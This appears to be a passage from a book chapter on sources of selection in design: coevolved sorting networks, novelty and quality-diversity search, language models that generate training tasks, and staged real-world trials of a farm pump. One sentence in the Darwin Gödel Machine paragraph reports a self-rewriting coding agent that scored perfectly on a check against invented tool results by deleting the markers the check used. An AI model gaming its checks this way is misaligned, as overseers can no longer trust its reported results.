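A network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort anything, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough to prove that a 16-number network works. In his first version, Hillis scored each network by the share of tests it passed in a random sample. He placed 65,536 networks on a grid, bred from the better half, and continued for up to 5,000 generations. A full run took over 300 million evaluations, while a human judge can manage only a few hundred. The best network used 65 comparisons. The population tended to get stuck on fairly good networks, because most changes made them worse before they could get better. Most of the tests had also become too easy to show which networks were best.

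He then added a second population, which he called parasites, each a set of 10 to 20 tests. In every generation, each network faced the parasite at the same place on the grid. The network scored by passing tests and the parasite by making the network fail, and both populations bred from their higher scorers. If many networks shared a fault, the tests that exposed it multiplied, so a mediocre network couldn't take over for long.

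The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons. The runs were also faster, because each network needed only a few tests per generation. Evolution still didn't match the human record of 60, even though Hillis gave the starting population the same 32 comparisons that begin most of the shortest known networks.

Hillis also decided what the networks were for. Taylor points out that the programs in systems like this one compete in a game somebody has specified and cannot invent a new one. Competition with rival programs can expose weaknesses in a pump's control software, but it won't show that farmers would prefer a pump without software.

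The contest can also go wrong by cycling, much as the three delivery vans beat one another in turn. Once no network has a particular fault, the tests that expose it tend to die out, and the fault can then return. Keeping old opponents in the contest can reduce this cycling, as it did in the Core War experiment.

In another failure, called disengagement, one side becomes so strong that the scores carry no information. If every parasite defeats every network completely, all the networks score zero and selection among them is random. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes rewarding parasites for doing only moderate harm, as many natural parasites do to their hosts. A set of tests that defeats three quarters of the networks might then score more than one that defeats them all. The paper's results suggest that this can help in evolving sorting networks.

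### Rewarding whatever is new

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley dropped the objective altogether. In their method, novelty search, a candidate scores well if it behaves differently from earlier ones. The program describes each candidate's behaviour by a few numbers and calculates

novelty = average distance to the k most similar behaviours,

comparing the candidate with the current population and with an archive of past novelties. Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres from the start. A robot that stops at 4 metres scores 1.5, and one that stops at 10 metres scores 7.5. The most novel candidates become the parents of the next generation. As the archive fills, behaviour that was once new stops earning anything.

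Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze. In one version of the search, a robot's score depended on how close to the goal it finished, measured in a straight line. In another, it depended on how far its final position was from those of other robots. They also tried choosing parents at random. These are the numbers of runs that produced a robot able to reach the goal:

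| Selection by | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tried |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. The hard maze has dead ends near the goal, so a robot must first move away from the goal to reach it. Rewarding closeness discards robots that do this. Novelty search keeps them because they have reached somewhere new, and their descendants can go further.

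An objective that measured distance along the corridors instead of through the walls would also have solved the problem, and anyone with a map could have written it. But a designer looking for a radically new product has no equivalent of that map, and may not know which poor early versions lead to a good one.

Novelty search fails when useless novelty is easy to find. In a maze with two outer walls removed, robots could wander into empty space and stop somewhere different every time without learning anything about the maze. Human designs can also be novel without being good. In Dorst and Cross's study, the design with the second-highest creativity score had the lowest overall score.

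### Who decides what counts as new

The maze experiment also relied on a well-chosen description of behaviour. The goal was a place, and Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped. If they had used its final speed, a robot that reached the goal at an ordinary speed would have scored nothing. Researchers usually design these descriptions by hand, as *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) explains. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that the variety such a search finds and the reward it eventually achieves depend on the beliefs of the person running it.

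Several experiments show how much this choice matters. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), groups of robots had to share a charging station. When two numbers closely related to the task described the robots' behaviour, novelty search found the same kinds of good solution as an ordinary objective did, and a greater variety of others. It did relatively badly with a longer description, because it searched through combinations of features that had little to do with one another. *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (2022) found that describing simulated robots by their entire final state, instead of just the features relevant to the task, made novelty search explore fewer final positions.

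A long description can be harmless. When Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. The extra numbers still described movement through the maze. The risk seems to come mainly from features that a candidate can vary without getting closer to something useful.

One remedy is to bring back an objective alongside novelty, as *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) does. Another is to reward curiosity. *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* uses a neural network to measure how surprising each step of a robot's behaviour is, so it needs no hand-written description of that behaviour. The method did consistently well on both exploration and reward.

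Quality-diversity search combines novelty and an objective in a different way. A pump designer might divide all possible pumps into 100 boxes, using ten ranges of weight and ten of water flow. The program keeps only the most efficient pump found so far in each box. In each round, it picks one of these pumps, changes it a little, and puts the result in the box that matches its weight and flow if that box is empty or the new pump is more efficient than the one already there. The program never compares a heavy pump with a light one, so nobody has to decide how to trade weight against efficiency. But somebody has to choose weight and flow as the features, and the comparison inside each box still uses a written score.

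The collection is useful when conditions change. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues used this kind of search to collect about 13,000 ways of walking for a six-legged robot. Then they damaged one of its legs. With no information about the damage, the robot tried a few promising gaits from the collection and in under two minutes found one that worked.

### Language models that set the tasks

Researchers can use a language model to judge whether something is interestingly new without a list of features. In 2023, Jenny Zhang and colleagues used one to choose tasks for a program that learns by practice. The system looked for tasks at which the program was improving, then used the language model to select those worth doing given what the program could already do. Without this selection, a program that had learned to collect five pieces of wood could go on to collect six, then seven, and so on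 indefinitely.

Language models can also write the tasks. In R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues described in 2025, two copies of a small model train each other. The writer produces mathematical problems, and the solver answers each one several times. The writer is rewarded most when about half the answers agree, a sign that the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. The solver then trains on the problems, with its most common answer to each treated as correct. One model's average score on mathematical tests rose by 6.5 points. But as the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these most common answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%.

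The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, keeps an archive of versions of a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The archive includes versions that score poorly as well as the best ones, since a poor version may have a useful descendant. The share of tasks the agent solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate test, the researchers wanted the agent to stop inventing the results of its tools, but one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on.

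These systems are much cheaper than asking people, who get tired. But a language model learns what is interesting from human writing, so it may overlook the same things people do. Nine designers and 21 students all thought of the newspapers, and a model trained on the work of people like them would probably suggest the newspapers too.

### Trials at full scale

Krähenbühl describes technical progress as constant, worldwide trial and error at full scale. He notes that in France alone, several tens of thousands of firms start up every year and about as many disappear. A new firm often depends on one promising product, and a closure often means the product has reached the end of its life or a new idea hasn't worked.

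Such a trial includes influences that nobody has thought of. A model of a farm pump covers only the loads and temperatures its programmers entered. A trial on a real farm also subjects the pump, all at once, to dust in the bearings, children hanging on the pipe, and an owner who uses it to fill a fish pond. Hayek valued competition for a similar reason.

Someone still has to decide what to record in a trial. When Bing showed faulty search results to real users, the number of queries rose, so counting queries would have favoured the worse results. A firm's survival is also a rough measure of its product, because a good pump can disappear from the market when its maker runs out of credit.

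Results can come very slowly. Krähenbühl's example is the contest between steam and electric trains. Engineers used and improved both throughout the first half of the twentieth century, and electric trains prevailed only from the 1960s. The outcome was not obvious in advance. At the end of the nineteenth century, many people favoured steam even for the Paris metro.

A trial's result also holds only under the conditions of that trial. Windmills, for example, lost to other sources of energy but later returned as wind turbines. Krähenbühl therefore suggests keeping a systematic record of abandoned designs and reviewing it from time to time. In his own field, engineers largely gave up analytical methods for finite-element calculations in the 1970s, but software for symbolic mathematics has since improved so much that some of the old methods might be competitive again.

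### Starting small and keeping a way back

A trial can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Releasing a product in stages limits the damage. Suppose that, unknown to its maker, one pump in a hundred has a fault that floods the farm:

| Pumps released | Chance of seeing at least one flood | Expected floods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 300 | 95% | 3 |
| 100,000 | practically certain | 1,000 |

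A maker that starts with 300 pumps will almost certainly discover the fault, and about three farms will flood instead of a thousand. To be equally sure of finding a fault that affects one pump in 10,000, it would need to start with about 30,000 pumps.

Small releases can miss problems that appear only after years of use or at full scale. A six-month trial can't show that a pump's seal perishes after five years. Three hundred pumps may not change the water table, but 100,000 may lower it enough to dry up the neighbours' wells. Sales figures won't include this loss because the neighbours didn't buy a pump. The maker has to measure the water level separately, and somebody outside the firm may have to set a limit.

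Staged release also requires that the firm can stop. Suppose a factory costs €10 million, and the pump has a 30% chance of bringing in €25 million before the cost of the factory and otherwise brings in nothing. Building the factory at once loses €2.5 million on average. The firm could instead spend €1 million on a trial with rented machinery. If the trial were perfectly accurate, the firm would build the factory only for a successful pump and gain €3.5 million on average (0.3 × 15 − 1).

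Real trials are less reliable. If this one is correct 80% of the time, for good pumps and bad ones alike, the average gain falls to €1.2 million. If it is correct less than about 70% of the time, the firm would do better to drop the project. The calculation also leaves out any cost of waiting, although a rival may use the time to copy the pump.

Rented machinery is easy to return, but a building stands for decades, and a plug standard is hard to withdraw once millions of appliances use it. Designers can keep more options open by making the uncertain part replaceable, for example with a pump controller that farmers can exchange without digging up the pipe. Making a part replaceable usually costs extra, so it makes most sense for the parts that are hardest to predict.

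### What each source costs and misses

The methods differ greatly in how many candidates they can handle and in how closely their verdicts match real success:

| Source of selection | Cost of one evaluation | Fidelity to the real environment | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | Seconds or minutes of a person's time | Good for taste, poor for anything the judge can't perceive | The judge gets tired, and a learned formula takes over |
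| Revised requirements | A round of design work or a complete computer search | Depends on the information the designers use | The requirements drift towards what is easy to achieve |
| Rivals | A fraction of a second if both sides are programs | Good within the rules of the contest | The contest goes in circles or becomes one-sided |
| Novelty | One simulation run and a comparison with the archive | None, apart from what the simulation includes | Candidates differ in ways that don't matter |
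| Real trials | Months or years, and any harm the design does | Highest, but only for the time, place and scale of the trial | The answer comes too late or conditions change |

A firm can use the cheap methods to decide which designs are worth an expensive trial. For the solar pump, it might evolve the control software against simulated faults, keep the most efficient design for each combination of weight and flow, and let farmers choose among a dozen of them. It could then install 300 pumps of the chosen design and measure both sales and the water levels in neighbours' wells.
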